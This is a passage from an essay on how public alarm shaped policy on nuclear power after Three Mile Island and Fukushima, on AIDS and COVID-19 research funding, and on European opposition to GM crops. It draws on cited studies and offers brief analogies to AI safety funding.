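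Critics think the industry gained too much control over its own oversight. *Who the Hell is Regulating Who* (1996), by the watchdog group POGO, takes its title from an NRC official who complained in 1987 that the agency had "essentially left it to the nuclear industry to regulate itself". In 2002 workers at Davis-Besse, the plant with the earlier stuck valve, found that acid had eaten into the reactor's lid until only a thin layer of steel remained. According to Lochbaum (2017), a nuclear engineer and critic of the NRC, a break there could have caused an accident worse than Three Mile Island. Managers had repeatedly blocked cleaning and inspection to save money and restart the reactor sooner, and inspections by INPO and the NRC had failed to stop them.

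The United States also pulled back from building reactors, but this began before the accident. Demand for electricity slowed after the 1973 oil shock while construction costs and interest rates rose, and utilities never finished any of the reactors they ordered between 1974 and 1978. They did complete many older orders, which raised the number of working reactors from about 70 in 1979 to 112 in 1990. Most of the new rules and INPO's inspections therefore applied to a growing industry.

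### Fukushima and the German reversal

On 11 March 2011 the strongest earthquake in Japan's recorded history sent a tsunami 13 to 15 metres high into the Fukushima Daiichi power station. The water cut off the power that ran the cooling system, and three reactors melted down. Japan's nuclear regulator gave the accident the highest rating on the international nuclear event scale, which only Chernobyl had received before.

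At the time, nuclear power supplied a quarter of Germany's electricity, according to Grist's *The cost of Germany going off nuclear power*. The previous autumn, Chancellor Angela Merkel had extended the lives of German reactors by an average of 12 years. Three days after the tsunami she suspended the extension, and the next day she announced that the oldest reactors would shut down for a three-month safety review. Hundreds of thousands of people marched against nuclear power later that month. On 27 March her party lost Baden-Württemberg, a state it had governed for 58 years. The Greens, who had campaigned against nuclear power since their founding, took over the state's government.

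Germany's parliament voted by 513 to 79 on 30 June 2011 to close every reactor by the end of 2022. Eight that were already offline never restarted, and the last three closed in April 2023 after a short extension during the energy crisis that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine. The official reactor safety commission had reported in May 2011 that German plants were better protected against floods and power cuts than Fukushima had been, so new technical evidence about them can't explain the reversal.

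### Equal shifts in opinion, different policies

In 2011, GlobeScan polled several countries for the BBC, repeating a question it had asked in 2005. The table shows the share of people who opposed building new reactors, including those content to keep the existing ones.

| Country | 2005 | 2011 | What happened to its reactors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 73% | 90% | Eight closed in 2011, and the other nine by 2023 |
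| France | 66% | 83% | All 58 stayed in service until two closed in 2020 |
| Japan | 76% | 84% | All had stopped by May 2012, and some have since restarted |

Opposition rose by 17 percentage points in both Germany and France, but only Germany gave up nuclear power. In Britain, support for new reactors rose from 33 to 37 per cent, and the government continued with plans to build some. The two polls were six years apart, so not all of the change is due to Fukushima, but the similar rise in Germany and France shows that a change in public attitude alone cannot explain what governments did.

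Part of the difference was practical. France got about three-quarters of its electricity from reactors and would have struggled to replace them, and the state owned most of the company that ran them. Germany got a quarter and had plenty of coal-fired plants. Party politics mattered too. An earlier German government, which included the Greens, had passed a phase-out law in 2002, so Merkel could largely return to an existing plan, and doing so took away her opponents' best issue. The French Greens had far less influence, though they helped secure a Socialist promise to cut the nuclear share of electricity to half by 2025. Later governments postponed that target and then dropped it.

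After Fukushima, most of Japan's reactors shut down without parliament ever voting to abandon nuclear power. Every reactor had to stop for inspection about once every 13 months, and by custom its owner needed the consent of local politicians to restart it. Few of them would give it after the accident, so the reactors went offline one by one. The public had also lost trust in the regulator that had to vouch for the reactors' safety, which belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power. In 2012 Japan replaced it with an independent regulator, which issued much stricter rules the next year. More than a dozen reactors have since restarted under those rules, so withdrawal and safer operation were two stages of the same response in Japan.

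Countries that kept their reactors running also improved them. The European Union tested all of its plants against extreme floods, earthquakes and power cuts, and American companies bought portable pumps and generators that could cool a reactor after its fixed equipment had failed. In the United States, INPO and an established regulator could promise a worried public that someone would check the work. Sweden's withdrawal was less permanent. Its voters backed a gradual phase-out in a referendum a year after Three Mile Island, but parliament repealed the ban on new reactors in 2010, and six of the country's 12 reactors still run.

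### The cost of the German phase-out

Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2022), in *The private and external costs of Germany's nuclear phase-out*, estimated what replaced the electricity from Germany's closed reactors. They used hourly power plant records to train a machine-learning model that predicts each plant's output, then ran it with the actual closures and again with the reactors still working. Winters, in *The Unintended Consequences*, gives yearly averages from the 2019 version of the study, which covered data up to 2017. The electricity figures are in terawatt-hours.

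| | With the closures | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | 86 | 139 |
| Hard coal | 118 | 90 |
| Lignite (brown coal) | 160 | 154 |
| Gas | 40 | 32 |
| Renewables and other sources | 176 | 176 |
| Net exports | 17 | 27 |
| Deaths a year from air pollution | 8,550 | 7,407 |

On these figures, the closures reduced the danger from reactors but led to about 1,100 extra deaths a year from air pollution, roughly 900 of them from burning hard coal. The published study estimates the total cost at €3 billion to €8 billion a year, mostly from those deaths. Jarvis and colleagues concluded that policymakers would have had to greatly overestimate the risk or cost of a nuclear accident to think the phase-out worthwhile.

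The table assumes that Germany would have built just as much wind and solar if its reactors had stayed open. If the phase-out encouraged more renewables, it caused less coal-burning than the table shows. The published version of the study allowed for faster growth in renewables, and coal and imports still replaced most of the lost power, according to *Out of phase*, a summary from emLab, the research group of one of the study's economists. The comparison also depends on what Germany would otherwise have done. The law in force on the day of the tsunami would have kept the reactors running for years, but under the 2002 law many would have closed at about the same time as they did.

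Estimates of the total deaths vary widely. A preprint, *The cost of Germany's nuclear power phase-out, Atomausstieg*, puts them at 5,800, while *The German Nuclear Phase-Out*, a report by Núñez-Mujica, Pineda and colleagues for a pro-nuclear campaign group, puts them at about 24,000. All of these numbers come from models, because individual deaths cannot be traced to the reactor closures. They also leave out what many Germans valued most, which was avoiding a very unlikely disaster and further radioactive waste. Even so, the estimates all indicate that the closures caused deaths.

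### Cold winters and hot summers in Japan

Before the accident Japan got about 30 per cent of its electricity from reactors. It replaced them mostly with imported fossil fuels, and electricity prices rose. Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2019), in *The Unintended Effects from Halting Nuclear Power Production*, asked whether people died because they could no longer afford to keep warm. They used regional differences in the price rises. Between January 2011 and December 2014, prices rose by 38 per cent in the Tokyo region but by only 14 per cent in Okinawa, which had never had a reactor.

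The economists followed 21 large cities month by month from 2007 to 2014 and compared each with itself over time, allowing for weather and for changes that affected the whole country. When electricity prices rose by 10 per cent, households used about 3 per cent less, with a delay of about two months because people react to their bills. Higher prices also made freezing weather deadlier, mainly through heart and circulatory disease, but did not make hot weather deadlier.

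The economists attributed 1,280 deaths in those cities between 2011 and 2014 to higher prices. The cities hold 28 per cent of Japan's population, so scaling the estimate to the whole country gave more than 4,500 deaths. By comparison, another study projected 130 deaths from the radiation, and a newspaper count put deaths from the evacuation at 1,232 by March 2015.

The abstract of an early version of the paper, *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (2019), said that ending nuclear production had contributed to more deaths than the accident. The later abstract omits this claim, but the text still includes it. The claim depends on scaling up the figure for 21 cities to all of Japan, because the 1,280 deaths in those cities are slightly fewer than the 1,362 from radiation and evacuation. The national figure assumes that the rest of Japan has the same weather as the 21 cities, yet temperatures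 fell below freezing for about 2,000 hours a year in the northern city of Sapporo and for only 43 in the cities of the Tokyo region. The shutdown also caused only part of the price rise, since oil was unusually expensive in 2012.

In *Energy Saving May Kill*, He and Tanaka (2023) studied the government's campaigns to save electricity and found a much larger effect, mostly in summer. Officials set regional targets for cuts of up to 15 per cent and urged people to set air conditioners at 28 °C or use fans instead. The measures were voluntary, but the average air-conditioner setting in the Tokyo and Tohoku regions rose from 24.1 to 26.4 °C in the first summer. He and Tanaka compared regions with higher and lower targets and estimated that the campaigns could have led to nearly 7,710 early deaths a year. They calculated that higher prices explained only 10 to 30 per cent of the fall in electricity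 use, which may be why Neidell and colleagues, who studied prices alone, found no effect in hot weather.

Heatstroke cases in June 2011 tripled from a year earlier, according to *Heatstroke cases up as Japan saves electricity* (2011), but late June was also the hottest since records began in 1961. Not all deaths from power-saving were due to public alarm, because the earthquake and tsunami had knocked out several power stations, including some that burned coal and gas. Eastern Japan would have been short of electricity that summer even if nobody had feared its remaining reactors.

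The argument that Japan's shutdown was an overreaction is stronger for the later years, when reactors far from the damage stood idle while the new regulator reviewed them. In 1979 the NRC also shut down the other American reactors of Three Mile Island's design, but most were running again within a few months, after their owners made the first modifications and retrained the operators.

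## AIDS and COVID-19: how two epidemics redirected medical research

Alarm about an epidemic becomes largely a demand for research, because governments can't shut down a virus as they can a reactor people fear. In the 1980s, AIDS in the United States mainly killed gay men and people who injected drugs, and patients had to organise before the government and its scientists would hurry. COVID-19 frightened almost everyone within a few weeks in early 2020, and rich governments paid for nearly anything that might speed up a vaccine, which they had in 11 months. AIDS research gained funding much more slowly but kept it for decades. Congress, by contrast, was already declining to fund pandemic preparation in 2022, when COVID-19 was still killing thousands of Americans a month.

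### The slow start on AIDS

On 5 June 1981 the Centers for Disease Control, the federal public health agency, reported that five young gay men in Los Angeles had caught a rare pneumonia. Doctors soon found more people whose immune systems had collapsed, including drug users and people with haemophilia. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, was the obvious agency to investigate, but its budget was shrinking. Adjusted for the rising cost of research, it fell by about 6 per cent in both 1981 and 1982, according to the Institute of Medicine's *The AIDS Research Program of the National Institutes of Health* (1991). A few NIH scientists studied the new disease anyway, with money taken from other work. Congress first provided extra funds, about $9 million, in July 1983.

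The NIH's usual way of funding research also slowed it down. Scientists normally sent the agency their own ideas, other scientists ranked them, and the highest-ranked got grants. That suits a mature field but does little for a disease nobody yet studies. As pressure from the public and Congress grew in the mid-1980s, the NIH advertised for research on particular questions, sped up its reviews and accepted some proposals with weaker scores. In 1986 it spent 53 per cent of its AIDS budget on contracts, in which the agency specifies the work, compared with about 5 per cent of the rest of its budget.

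President Reagan did not give a major speech on AIDS until 31 May 1987, by which time more than 20,000 Americans had died of it. Research spending had started to climb well before then, as the Institute of Medicine figures show:

| Fiscal year | NIH spending on AIDS | Increase on the year before |
|---|---|---|
| 1982 | $3.4m | |
| 1983 | $21.7m | 546% |
| 1984 | $44.1m | 104% |
| 1985 | $63.7m | 44% |
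| 1986 | $134.7m | 111% |
| 1987 | $260.9m | 94% |
| 1988 | $473.3m | 81% |
| 1989 | $602.3m | 27% |
| 1990 | $740.5m | 23% |
| 1991 (budgeted) | $804.6m | 9% |

ACT UP, the most famous of the AIDS protest groups, began in New York in March 1987. By then, spending had been roughly doubling for two years, and Congress had passed the 1987 budget the previous October, so ACT UP can't have caused the first surge. The death of the film star Rock Hudson in October 1985 is a more likely influence, because it made AIDS feel relevant to people who had thought it was someone else's problem. The number of cases was also roughly doubling each year, and scientists had identified the virus, which gave them something definite to study. Quieter gay organisations had also been lobbying Congress for several years. The table doesn't show how much each of these factors contributed, but it does suggest that ACT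 UP's main achievement was to change how researchers tested drugs and how soon patients could get them.

Money then arrived faster than the NIH could comfortably use it. Hiring limits left the agency with too few staff to plan and supervise the new programmes. It doubled its space for AIDS work between July 1988 and March 1990 but still had far less than it had planned. There were, however, more good proposals than it expected to fund. In 1991 the NIH expected to fund only about a quarter of nearly 1,000 approved applications for AIDS grants, although reviewers rated 37 per cent of applications excellent or outstanding. The expansion did not obviously take money from research on other diseases. NIH spending on everything except AIDS grew by about 16 per cent between 1981 and 1990, after adjusting for changes in research costs, though it might have grown more without AIDS.

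### Protests at the drug agency and the NIH

In March 1987 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved AZT, the first drug against the AIDS virus. Researchers had stopped the main trial early because 19 patients taking a placebo had died, compared with one taking AZT. The result was good news, but it also showed patients the risk of being in the half given a placebo. AZT was toxic and cost about $10,000 a year, and other drugs were years from approval. *AIDS and Objectivity*, a review in Issues in Science and Technology of a history by the sociologist Steven Epstein, traces the FDA's transformation to conflicts over trials and approval that began with AZT.

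More than 1,000 ACT UP members and supporters surrounded the FDA's headquarters near Washington on 11 October 1988, and police arrested about 180 of them. The protesters had prepared detailed demands, including an end to placebo trials for deadly diseases and earlier access to experimental drugs. Eight days later, the FDA announced that it might approve drugs for life-threatening illnesses after the second of the usual three phases of human trials. The timing overstates the protesters' influence, because a White House task force on cutting regulation, led by Vice-President George H. W. Bush, had asked for such a plan that summer, and conservatives who disliked drug regulation had been pushing in the same direction. The FDA had also allowed doctors to give some unapproved drugs to very sick patients since 1987.

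ACT UP's influence is clearer in the "parallel track", which let patients who could not join a drug trial receive the drug while the trial went on. Activists proposed it, and Anthony Fauci, who ran the NIH's AIDS programme, endorsed it in June 1989. More than 20,000 people got ddI, the second AIDS drug, through this kind of expanded access before its approval in 1991.

The FDA formally adopted accelerated approval in 1992. A company normally has to show that a drug makes patients live longer or feel better. Under the new rule, it could win approval by showing that the drug improved a measurement reasonably likely to predict such a benefit, and then had to confirm the benefit in a later trial. For AIDS, the measurement was the number of CD4 cells, the immune cells that HIV destroys.

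A large European trial called Concorde exposed the risk of this shortcut in 1993. Healthy people with the virus who started AZT early had higher CD4 counts than those who waited, but they did not live longer. Some of the activists who had fought for speed then changed their minds. In 1994 the Treatment Action Group, a breakaway from ACT UP, infuriated other activists by asking the FDA not to approve a new drug until a large trial had shown what it did for patients.

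By the spring of 1990, activists wanted a say in which drugs scientists studied. On 21 May about 1,000 of them demonstrated at the NIH. They complained that its trials network tested too many variations on AZT, neglected the infections that killed patients and enrolled too few women and black people. Fauci had already been meeting them, over the objections of some colleagues. That year the network gave activists seats on its committees.

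### How patients learned to argue with scientists

AIDS activists earned a role in helping to design experiments, which scientists do not usually give to protesters. Epstein examined how they did so in *The Construction of Lay Expertise* (1995) and, at greater length, in his book *Impure Science* (1996). The activists began by learning the technical language. Iris Long, a retired chemist, taught ACT UP members how trials worked, and Mark Harrington, whose background was in film, compiled a glossary of the terms he had not understood. Members read journals and attended conferences, and researchers eventually found that they could discuss viruses and statistics with the activists.

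Activists' influence depended both on their knowledge and on researchers' need for patients. In AZT's early trials, some participants had chemists test their capsules to find out whether they were getting a placebo, and others shared their pills so that everyone would get some of the drug. People also secretly took medicines that the rules banned. When many participants do these things, a trial produces misleading results, so scientists wanted the help of activists who could speak for patients and persuade them to cooperate.

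Activists also combined moral arguments with scientific ones. They said that forbidding dying people to take other medicines during a trial was cruel, and that it was bad science because patients would lie about it. Some statisticians already thought that trials should resemble ordinary medical practice, with varied patients who take other drugs, so activists could join an existing argument among experts instead of attacking experts in general.

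Epstein also saw drawbacks. The activists who mastered the science were mostly well-educated white men, and the more time they spent with researchers, the further they drifted from other members, who suspected them of having joined the other side. The quarrel helped to split ACT UP's New York group in early 1992. The activists' success is hard to copy because they knew who they were and what was killing them, whereas most people who might suffer from a future AI disaster have no such reason to organise. AI companies also do not need those people's cooperation to run an experiment.

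### What lobbying does for a disease

Advocates for other diseases noticed what AIDS activists had done. The number of large American non-profits devoted to particular diseases grew from about 400 in the early 1990s to more than 1,000 by 2003, according to the University of Michigan's *Disease advocacy has changed how medical research is funded*, a summary of work by the sociologist Rachel Kahn Best. This growth let researchers compare many diseases to see whether lobbying brings in money.

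Best followed 53 diseases from 1989 to 2007. She matched federal research spending on each disease with its death toll, the tax records of its non-profits and its advocates' appearances at congressional hearings. Diseases with strong advocates gained millions of dollars more over the period than those with weak advocates. The Dish's *The Disease Lobbies* (2013) quotes an article by the journalist Virginia Hughes, which reported that each $1,000 of lobbying was associated, on average, with $25,000 more in research money the following year. Hughes added that cause and effect were impossible to separate. Advocates may spend more when a scientific advance or a sympathetic committee chairman has already made new money likely.

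A second study, *Can Private Money Buy Public Science?* (Hegde and Sampat, 2015), analysed lobbying for a larger set of 955 rarer diseases between 1998 and 2008 and traced how it reached the NIH. Congress usually urges the agency to do more about a disease, in the reports that accompany spending bills, rather than ordering it to spend a given sum. The NIH responds by inviting proposals on that disease. Lobbying was associated with more of this encouragement, which was associated with more of these invitations. Grants for ideas that scientists submitted unprompted, which were the great majority, showed no such association.

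Lobbying accounted for between 3 and 15 per cent of the NIH's new spending on rare diseases, according to NYU Stern's *New Research Finds that Special Interest Lobbying Does Influence NIH Research Funding*. This small share is compatible with Best's figure of 25 to 1, because lobbying costs so little compared with research that it can bring one group a large return without changing the whole budget much. Hegde and Sampat also found that lobbying was more likely to be associated with extra funding when scientists had promising leads to follow. Advocates may therefore help officials find good opportunities as well as capture money for themselves.

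Advocacy does not help all patients equally. The Los Angeles Times' *Medical research funding tied to advocacy, study finds* (2012) reported that the losers in Best's results were mostly diseases that affect women, such as cervical cancer, and black Americans, such as sickle cell anaemia. Breast cancer, which has well-organised advocates, was an exception. Lung and liver cancer gained less than their death rates would predict, apparently because people blamed the patients for smoking or drinking. AIDS carried at least as much stigma, yet for a time it received more research money than any other disease, so organisation can evidently overcome stigma. Organising is harder when a disease kills very quickly. *Advocacy's Power and the Disease Olympics* (Hughes, 2013) describes a congresswoman who asked a friend with pancreatic cancer why she had never heard from other patients, and he told her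 they were dead.

The success of AIDS activists also produced a backlash. In 1984 a breast cancer campaigner complained that the NIH was spending about $11,000 on research per AIDS patient and $400 per breast cancer patient. The comparison was slightly unfair, because a new disease has few patients and AIDS was spreading fast. AIDS also killed people young, so its share of the budget looked less generous when the Institute of Medicine counted years of life lost instead of deaths. But Congress took up the idea of "dollars per death" and pressed the NIH to follow it, and over the 19 years Best studied, funding came to match each disease's death toll more closely.

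Scientists disliked this, since the deadliest disease is not always the one they can do most about. In 2012 a bill to spend $888 million over five years on pancreatic cancer alone was close to passing when researchers objected that Congress was overriding the NIH's judgement. Its sponsors took out the money and widened the bill to cover other hard-to-treat cancers, and it became law.

### A vaccine in 11 months

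Chinese scientists published the genetic sequence of the COVID-19 virus on 10 January 2020. Within three days the NIH and Moderna, a young biotechnology company, had settled on a vaccine design, and a volunteer received the first dose on 16 March. On 11 December the FDA authorised a vaccine from Pfizer and its German partner BioNTech, after a trial with more than 43,000 participants. It authorised Moderna's a week later. The previous record for a new vaccine was about four years, for mumps in the 1960s.

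Governments gained most of that time by doing in parallel what companies normally do in sequence. A company usually waits for each trial to succeed before it pays for the next, and builds a factory only once it has a product to sell. The American programme Operation Warp Speed supported several vaccines based on different technologies and paid to make doses before anyone knew whether they worked, accepting that it would have to throw away the doses of any vaccine that failed. Companies overlapped the phases of their trials but still ran the large final trials. Those finished quickly partly because infections were soaring that autumn, and Pfizer needed only 170 cases of illness among its participants to show that its vaccine worked.

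*US public investment in development of mRNA covid-19 vaccines* (Lalani and colleagues, 2023) estimates that American public spending on these vaccines was at least $31.9 billion up to March 2022. The vaccines use messenger RNA (mRNA) to instruct the body's cells to make a harmless piece of the virus. About $29.2 billion bought doses, and $2.2 billion paid for clinical trials. Research before the pandemic had cost just $337 million over 35 years, though this figure covers only grants that Lalani and colleagues could link closely to the vaccines.

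The COVID-19 vaccines depended on that older research. In 2005 Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman had reported a chemical change that stopped mRNA from provoking a violent immune reaction. Other scientists had developed tiny fat bubbles to carry it into cells. While working on MERS, a related virus that appeared in 2012, an NIH team had learned how to hold the spike on the virus's surface in the shape that the immune system needs to recognise. The team belonged to a research centre that President Clinton had set up to look for an AIDS vaccine. The NIH also ran its COVID-19 trials through a network that it assembled largely from its AIDS trial groups. Some of the speed of vaccine development in 2020 therefore came from what AIDS activists and their allies in Congress had won 30 years earlier.

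AIDS also shows how little money can do when scientists lack the crucial idea. When the American health secretary announced the discovery of the AIDS virus in April 1984, she hoped to have a vaccine ready for testing in about two years. More than four decades later, there is still no vaccine that works. The virus mutates rapidly and hides in the DNA of the cells it infects, and people almost never develop a natural immunity that a vaccine could imitate, whereas most people's immune systems can clear the COVID-19 virus unaided. Treatment for AIDS took 15 years to become really effective, but when doctors began combining new drugs in 1996, the American death rate from AIDS fell by almost half within a year.

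An emergency budget can thus speed up testing, manufacturing and paperwork, which people already know how to do, but it helps much less with a problem that nobody knows how to solve. AI safety involves both kinds of work. A government could pay for more evaluations and better computer security immediately, but a reliable method of alignment may need ideas that no one has had yet.

### Scientists who changed subject

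Vaccine developers were mostly specialists who had been working on similar problems for years. Many other scientists set aside their existing work to study COVID-19. *The rapid, massive growth of COVID-19 authors in the scientific literature* (Ioannidis et al., 2021) counted 720,801 people who had published on COVID-19 by August 2021. They included specialists from all 174 fields into which the paper divided science. In 109 of those fields, at least a tenth of the most-cited active researchers had published on the disease. These figures set an upper limit on how many researchers changed subject, because a single article was enough to be counted. The shift was still much faster than any that had followed AIDS, Ebola or Zika.

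The newcomers' work was often less useful than its volume suggests. Two FDA officials, Kevin Bugin and Janet Woodcock, reviewed 2,895 arms of COVID-19 treatment trials (an arm is a group of patients who get the same treatment) and found that only about 5 per cent were both randomised and large enough to give a clear answer. Hospitals worldwide had started small trials of the same few drugs. Britain did better by asking doctors to enrol patients in a handful of national trials. One of these, RECOVERY, showed within about 100 days that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, cut deaths among patients on ventilators by a third.

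Hill, Yin, Stein and colleagues (2025) measured the cost of changing subject across science as a whole in *The pivot penalty in research*, published in *Nature*. They used about 26 million papers from 1970 to 2020, along with more than a million American patents. To judge how far an author had moved, they compared the journals that a new paper cited with those that the same author's earlier papers had cited:

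pivot = 1 − (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

Here *a* lists how often the new paper cites each journal, and *b* does the same for the author's earlier work. The fraction, known as cosine similarity, measures how closely the two lists match. Scores range from 0, for an author who cites the same journals in the same proportions, to 1, for one who cites entirely different journals. An author who used to cite journals X and Y equally, and now cites Y and Z equally, scores 0.5.

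The researchers counted a paper as high-impact if it was among the 5 per cent most cited in its field and year. Of the papers whose authors had hardly moved from their earlier research, 7.4 per cent were high-impact, compared with only 2.2 per cent of those whose authors had moved furthest. The gap appeared in nearly every field and had widened over five decades. COVID-19 papers as a group attracted a huge number of citations, but those by authors who had moved far from their earlier research still did worse than those by authors who had stayed close to it.

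Researchers may change subject because their careers are going badly, in which case the move did not cause the poor results. Hill and colleagues therefore also looked at researchers whom an outside shock had pushed into moving, such as the retraction of a paper their own work relied on, and found a penalty there as well. The Unjournal's *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), a review of an earlier version, praised the data but suggested other explanations, including changes in what journals like to publish and the time rewards take to arrive. The reviewer also questioned using journals instead of fields to measure how far researchers had moved.

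Citations are a poor measure of a paper's value in an emergency, because a competent but unoriginal trial can save many lives. The penalty also applies to the move itself. Once researchers have published in a new field for some time, further papers there no longer count as far from their earlier work. Alarm can therefore bring in many newcomers within months, but they take longer to become good at the work, as researchers who moved into AI safety presumably would.

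### After the emergency

In January 2021, 78 per cent of Americans told the Pew Research Center that dealing with the coronavirus should be a top priority for the president and Congress. Two years later, 26 per cent said so. Concern about COVID-19 closely followed Downs's issue-attention cycle, and this time governments had built little that would last after public concern faded.

In September 2021, President Biden proposed spending $65 billion over seven to ten years to prepare for future pandemics, and in March 2022 he asked for $88 billion over five years. Congress provided neither. In December 2022 it created a White House office for pandemic preparedness but gave it hardly any money, and the second Trump administration left the office almost without staff in 2025. The office lacked the staying power that Peters and Hogwood saw in new agencies because it had no money or clients of its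 own.

International funds also fell short. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which pays for vaccine research, asked donors for $3.5 billion in March 2022 and initially got about $1.5 billion. The World Health Organization (WHO) and the World Bank estimated that poorer countries needed another $10.5 billion a year from abroad to prepare for outbreaks. The fund they helped set up for this purpose raised about $2 billion in its first two years.

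After SARS killed almost 800 people in 2002 and 2003, several groups began work on coronavirus vaccines, but they lost their backers once the disease disappeared. Peter Hotez, a vaccine scientist in Texas, told Congress in March 2020 that his team had made a SARS vaccine years earlier but could not find the money to test it in people. Alarm about Ebola, by contrast, led governments and charities to found the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI) in 2017. Within two weeks of the publication of the COVID-19 virus's genetic sequence, CEPI was paying Moderna and others to make vaccines.

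Vaccines became a partisan issue in the United States. On 5 August 2025 the health department, under Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a longtime critic of vaccines, announced it was winding down 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million. It had already cancelled Moderna's contract for a bird flu vaccine. These decisions ended some of the work that had grown out of Operation Warp Speed, which Trump's first administration had funded. Kennedy said mRNA vaccines did not protect well against infections of the nose and throat. They prevent infection only partly and briefly, but they greatly reduce the risk of dying, and no other technology can produce a new vaccine as fast.

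In May 2025, after more than three years of talks, the WHO's member countries adopted a pandemic treaty at the World Health Assembly. To get that far, negotiators postponed their hardest dispute, over what poorer countries should receive for sharing samples of dangerous viruses with vaccine makers. They left it to an annex, which the Assembly must adopt before countries can sign the treaty. Sixty countries must then ratify the treaty for it to take effect. In late 2026 it was still not in force, and the United States had left the WHO that January.

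AIDS research had much steadier support. *AIDS Funding for Federal Government Programs* (Johnson and Coleman, 2005) shows NIH spending on it growing from $1.6 billion in fiscal 1998 to $2.9 billion in 2005. Congress roughly doubled the whole NIH budget in the first five of those years, so the increase reflects AIDS's fixed place in the budget rather than rising concern about the disease. A 1993 law had given a single NIH office authority over AIDS research, and for about two decades the agency followed an informal rule of giving the disease around a tenth of its money, which it dropped only in 2015.

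AIDS also continued to have advocates. People with HIV need drugs for the rest of their lives, and once the drugs worked, a growing number of patients could speak up, with support from clinics and companies. Most of the growth in federal spending went to their treatment. Research and prevention fell from 51 per cent of the health department's AIDS spending in 1992 to about 27 per cent in 2005. People who had recovered from COVID-19 mostly wanted to forget it, apart from those with lasting symptoms, and the next pandemic has no patients yet who could form an advocacy group.

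Programmes with strong constituencies can still be cut. In May 2025 the NIH told the two groups that led its search for an HIV vaccine, at Duke University and Scripps Research, that it would not renew their funding.

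## Genetically modified crops: why Europe turned against them and the United States did not

Genetically modified (GM) crops are plants whose genes scientists have altered directly, for instance by adding one from a bacterium. Unlike AIDS activists, who spoke for people who were dying, European campaigners against GM crops had no victims to point to, and scientists have found none since. Yet between 1996 and 1999 they helped turn much of the public, the supermarkets and several governments against the crops, and the European Union (EU) approved no new ones for about six years. By 1999, American farmers were growing the same kinds of crop on about half of their soybean land, with little public opposition.

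### From soya shipments to supermarket withdrawals

The first GM crop to reach European food on a large scale was a soybean from the American company Monsanto. It tolerates the weedkiller glyphosate, so a farmer can spray a whole field and kill only the weeds. American farmers first grew it commercially in 1996, and that autumn's harvest arrived in European ports mixed with ordinary soybeans. Many processed foods contain soybeans, and shoppers could not tell which products contained the modified ones.

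The spring of 1996 was a bad time to ask people to trust food regulators. On 20 March the British government announced that BSE, or mad cow disease, had probably infected people, several of whom had died. Ministers had insisted for years that beef was safe. *More than a Food Fight*, in Issues in Science and Technology, says the British public trusted Greenpeace more than its own government, and that over a fifth of the public thought ordinary tomatoes had no genes but GM ones did.

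BSE did not turn shoppers against GM food at once. In February 1996 two British supermarket chains had begun selling purée made from GM tomatoes. The tins were clearly labelled, cost less by weight than ordinary purée, and sold well for more than two years.

In February 1997 Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell. Dolly had nothing to do with GM food, but she made genetics look sinister. In *Agricultural Biotechnology and Public Attitudes in the European Union*, Gaskell (2000) recalled that within a day the press went from celebrating a world first to using phrases like "Hitler's dream". That same month Austria and Luxembourg banned an insect-resistant maize that the EU had just approved. In April more than 1.2 million Austrians, about a fifth of the electorate, signed a petition against GM crops.

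British supermarkets had begun to drop GM ingredients before the newspapers campaigned against them. Iceland, a small chain whose chief executive belonged to Greenpeace, did so in March 1998. That August, the biochemist Arpad Pusztai said on television that GM potatoes had stunted the growth of rats. Several newspapers spent weeks in early 1999 attacking "Frankenstein foods" before the Royal Society judged his experiment flawed. Friends of the Earth handed out leaflets to press the larger chains to follow Iceland, and they had done so by the spring of 1999. Gaskell thought they acted less out of concern for safety than to avoid losing customers to one another. In his focus groups, people took the withdrawals as proof that they had been eating something unsafe.

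### What Europeans told pollsters

The EU's Eurobarometer surveys tracked the change. The table, from the European Commission's *Europeans and Biotechnology in 2010* (2010), shows what percentage of people with an opinion agreed that GM food should be encouraged. The last column gives each government's position at the ministers' meeting of June 1999.

| Country | 1996 | 1999 | 2002 | 2005 | 2010 | June 1999 |
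|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | 33 | 33 | 35 | 31 | 32 | Block approvals |
| France | 43 | 28 | 28 | 23 | 16 | Block approvals |
| Greece | 49 | 21 | 26 | 14 | 10 | Block approvals |
| Italy | 51 | 42 | 35 | 42 | 24 | Block approvals |
| Luxembourg | 44 | 29 | 26 | 16 | 19 | Block approvals |
| Austria | 22 | 26 | 33 | 24 | 23 | Take great caution |
| Germany | 47 | 42 | 40 | 22 | 22 | Take great caution |
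| Spain | 66 | 58 | 61 | 53 | 35 | Take great caution |
| Britain | 52 | 37 | 46 | 35 | 44 | Neither |

Gaskell measured the change differently, sorting people by whether they found GM food useful, risky and morally acceptable, and whether they would encourage it. Three patterns of answers were common, one of opposition and two of support. Among people who fit one of these patterns, about half of everyone interviewed, opponents rose from 39 per cent in 1996 to 53 per cent in 1999. Among all respondents, these consistent opponents rose only from 20 to 24 per cent, while supporters of both kinds fell from 32 to 21 per cent in total. A large part of the change was therefore a loss of support rather than a rise in firm opposition.

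Some of the fall in support for GM food may have resulted from the decisions of supermarkets and ministers. Pollsters did the first round of interviews in late 1996, months after the BSE announcement, and about half of Britons with an opinion still favoured GM food. They did the second in November 1999, after the supermarkets and ministers had acted.

### How five countries stopped approvals

The EU approved each GM crop for all its members at once. If any country objected to an application, national representatives voted on it, with larger countries holding more votes. Approval needed 62 of the 87 votes, so any group with 26 could block it. Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg had 30 between them.

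Approvals had already dried up by the time these five countries made their position public. According to BioCentury's *Timeline lengthens for GM approvals* (1999), the EU had approved no GM crop since April 1998. In May 1999 American researchers reported that pollen from insect-resistant maize could kill monarch butterfly caterpillars in the laboratory, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, put new applications on hold. (Later field studies found the danger to monarchs negligible.)

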